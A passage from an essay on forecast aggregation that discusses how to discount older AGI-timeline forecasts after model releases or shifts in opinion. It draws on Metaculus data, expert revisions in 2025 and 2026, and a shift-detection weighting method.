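Forecasters can also change their minds when no new model has been released. The possible downturn on Metaculus in December 2021 has no obvious cause. METR's November 2026 report, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single source of their latest revision, assessed one company's progress. A rule that discounts older forecasts only after a new model is released would have left their August forecasts at full weight.

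Publicity causes the opposite problem. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks the enormous attention given to the AI 2027 scenario helped change the mood in 2025. The scenario was a story in which companies automate AI research in 2027, but even its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. A rule that treats every burst of excitement as a capability shock could discount sober forecasts because of a story that revealed no new capability.

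### Releases that made timelines longer

A release can also be disappointing. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had put the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 at 25%. He lowered this to about 15%, and lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

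Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much larger training runs would produce a sudden jump in the length of software task that AI could complete, perhaps to tasks that take a person eight hours. No such jump had occurred, so he considered very short timelines less likely. Progress had continued, and on METR's measure the task length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

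A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap instead of impressive. Someone, evidently Greenblatt, replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the update didn't come from GPT-5, and that the release was an occasion to write up what he had learned over the year. Treating August 2025 as the date of a shock would therefore date much of his evidence too late.

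Wiblin says timelines generally shortened when OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, came out, then lengthened again in the second half of 2025. The models had become much better at mathematics and coding, but this didn't carry over as well as people had hoped to messier work, such as booking a flight. Much of their improvement also came from giving them more time to think, which companies couldn't keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. Wiblin says he isn't very confident in this explanation.

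During 2025, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. This shift of a little over two years is much smaller than the ESPAI's 13, but the typical wait at the start of 2025 was also much shorter. Both shifts were about a third of the original wait, so anyone who counts the ESPAI shift as a shock has a good reason to count the Metaculus shift too. Forecasts with short waits would need smaller values of both s and J than those in the worked example.

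Forecasts soon moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in early 2026 that Eli Lifland's median for full coding automation had shifted from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that Kokotajlo's had also shifted earlier. Todd's later review found that most of the recent forecasts had been too slow. He said it had been unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older one.

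Many of the people who lengthened their AGI timelines in 2025 now seem to have been wrong to do so, but that doesn't justify leaving those revisions out of an event rule. Nobody could have known in August 2025 how the next year would go, so nobody could have followed a rule that counts only the revisions that later looked right.

### Why a one-sided trigger gives early dates

Suppose an event rule excludes all older forecasts after each impressive release, but excludes none after a disappointing one. Suppose also that equal numbers of people give new forecasts after every release, and that an impressive release moves the date when people currently expect AGI five years earlier, while a disappointing one moves it five years later.

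| Latest event | Current opinion | Average when only impressive releases trigger the rule | Average when both kinds do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Impressive release | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Disappointing release | 2050 | 2047.5 | 2050 |
| Disappointing release | 2055 | 2050 | 2055 |
| Impressive release | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

The one-sided rule removes late dates as soon as opinion moves earlier, but keeps early dates when opinion moves later. Its average is therefore sometimes right, sometimes too early, and never too late. Averaging all the forecasts would err in both directions. After the first impressive release, for example, it would give 2047.5, which is too late.

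This bias is easy to introduce by accident. People remember ChatGPT's release as a turning point because it impressed them, but they often don't mark the date of a model that falls short of expectations, and a breakthrough that never happens has no date to mark.

If forecasters have mostly underestimated AI and so predict AGI too late, it is better to estimate by how much and subtract that openly than to rely on a one-sided rule to correct the error. The rule would push the forecast towards earlier dates, but the size of the push would depend on how often companies released impressive products and how many people happened to forecast between releases.

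### Choosing events before seeing the forecasts

Naming the events in advance makes it harder to choose them for their effect on the result. Silver has a list of landmark events for elections, and its categories were in his model before Biden withdrew, but he still had to choose a special cut-off for polls about Harris. Such lists are useful for familiar kinds of event but can't cover every case.

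For AI, the list could name results instead of products. A rule might count a year as a shock if the best score on a particular benchmark at the end of the year falls above or below the range that forecasters gave an 80% chance, so that disappointing and impressive years count on the same terms. AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly, so under such a rule it wouldn't have counted as a shock to their forecasts, despite the excitement about o3.

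The weakness is that someone has to choose benchmarks that matter for AGI. Scores on a mathematics test could match expectations while AI got unexpectedly good at running a business. A written scenario covers more kinds of progress. The AI Futures Project compares events with the scenario AI 2027, and estimated in August 2026 that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Someone could decide in advance how fast or slow progress would have to be for them to start discounting older forecasts. The estimate depends on which measures are included, so they would have to choose the measures in advance too.

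### Triggers based on changed forecasts

A trigger can instead depend on how much people's estimates change when they forecast again. Nobody then has to predict which events will matter, and the trigger can fire whether the new estimates are earlier or later.

Hassoun and colleagues tested such a rule on 650 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had been open for an average of 145 days. For each point in a question's history, their method estimates the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It starts by assuming that a change is equally likely after any forecast, with one change expected for every ten forecasts. It then weights each forecast by the probability that the latest change came before it.

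On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, forecasts shifted in early August. The method gave forecasts made after the shift a weight of at least 0.8 and earlier ones less than 0.25. If the forecasts show no clear change, the weights stay close to those from ordinary exponential decay.

| Way of combining the forecasts | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Weighted median based on shifts in the forecasts | 0.137 |
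| Plain median | 0.143 |
| Median of the newest 20% | 0.143 |
| Median with exponential decay | 0.151 |

The improvement over the plain median was also small but clear on the paper's other measures, while the newest 20% of forecasts did worse than the plain median. The comparison puts exponential decay at a disadvantage because each step back from the newest forecast lowered the weight by a tenth, which is like relying on about 19 equally weighted forecasts, however many a question had. A slower decay might have done better.

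A method that follows the crowd also follows its mistakes. Hassoun and colleagues show several questions on which their method tracked a change in opinion that turned out to be wrong, perhaps because people had overreacted to the news. These failures show up in the scores when questions resolve soon. If people overreacted to news about AGI, such a method could remove the older forecasts that might have balanced the overreaction, and nobody would know for years.

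A trigger for AGI forecasts should track the same people over time, so that newcomers can't set it off, but the average of a small panel is noisy. Suppose ten people each have a typical error of 15 years, and their old and new errors have a correlation of 0.8. With no real change in opinion, their average date will typically move by about 3 years. A trigger set at 5 years would fire by chance about one time in ten. With 40 people, the typical movement would be about 1.5 years and false alarms would be rare. The trigger should also use everyone invited to answer again, not only those who volunteer a new forecast.

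The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is well suited to this because the institute already surveys it every month, although not always with the same questions. Asking for an AGI date each time would show changes in forecasts that no model release explains, including slow ones.

### Mixed rules

StarMine and Silver both combine age with events, and there are good reasons to do the same for AGI forecasts. The event term accounts for large, identifiable changes in either direction. The age term accounts for smaller news that nobody has listed. It also limits the damage from a missed event, because a forecast will eventually lose weight even if no event triggers a discount.

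To use the formula this way, one could estimate J from the average shift among people who forecast again, and q from how much their dates change between events. With few repeated forecasts, both estimates will be rough, so it is worth trying several values, such as 10 and 190 for q, and reporting the result for each. If the combined date barely changes, the choice of rule matters little.

Forecasters can make much of this discounting unnecessary by confirming forecasts that they still believe. Metaculus lets people reaffirm an old prediction, which gives it a new date. If a respondent to the 2022 ESPAI had looked at GPT-4 in April 2023 and reaffirmed 2060, the forecast's age and the number of shocks counted against it would both have gone back to zero. It would have deserved the weight of a new forecast even though the predicted year was the same.
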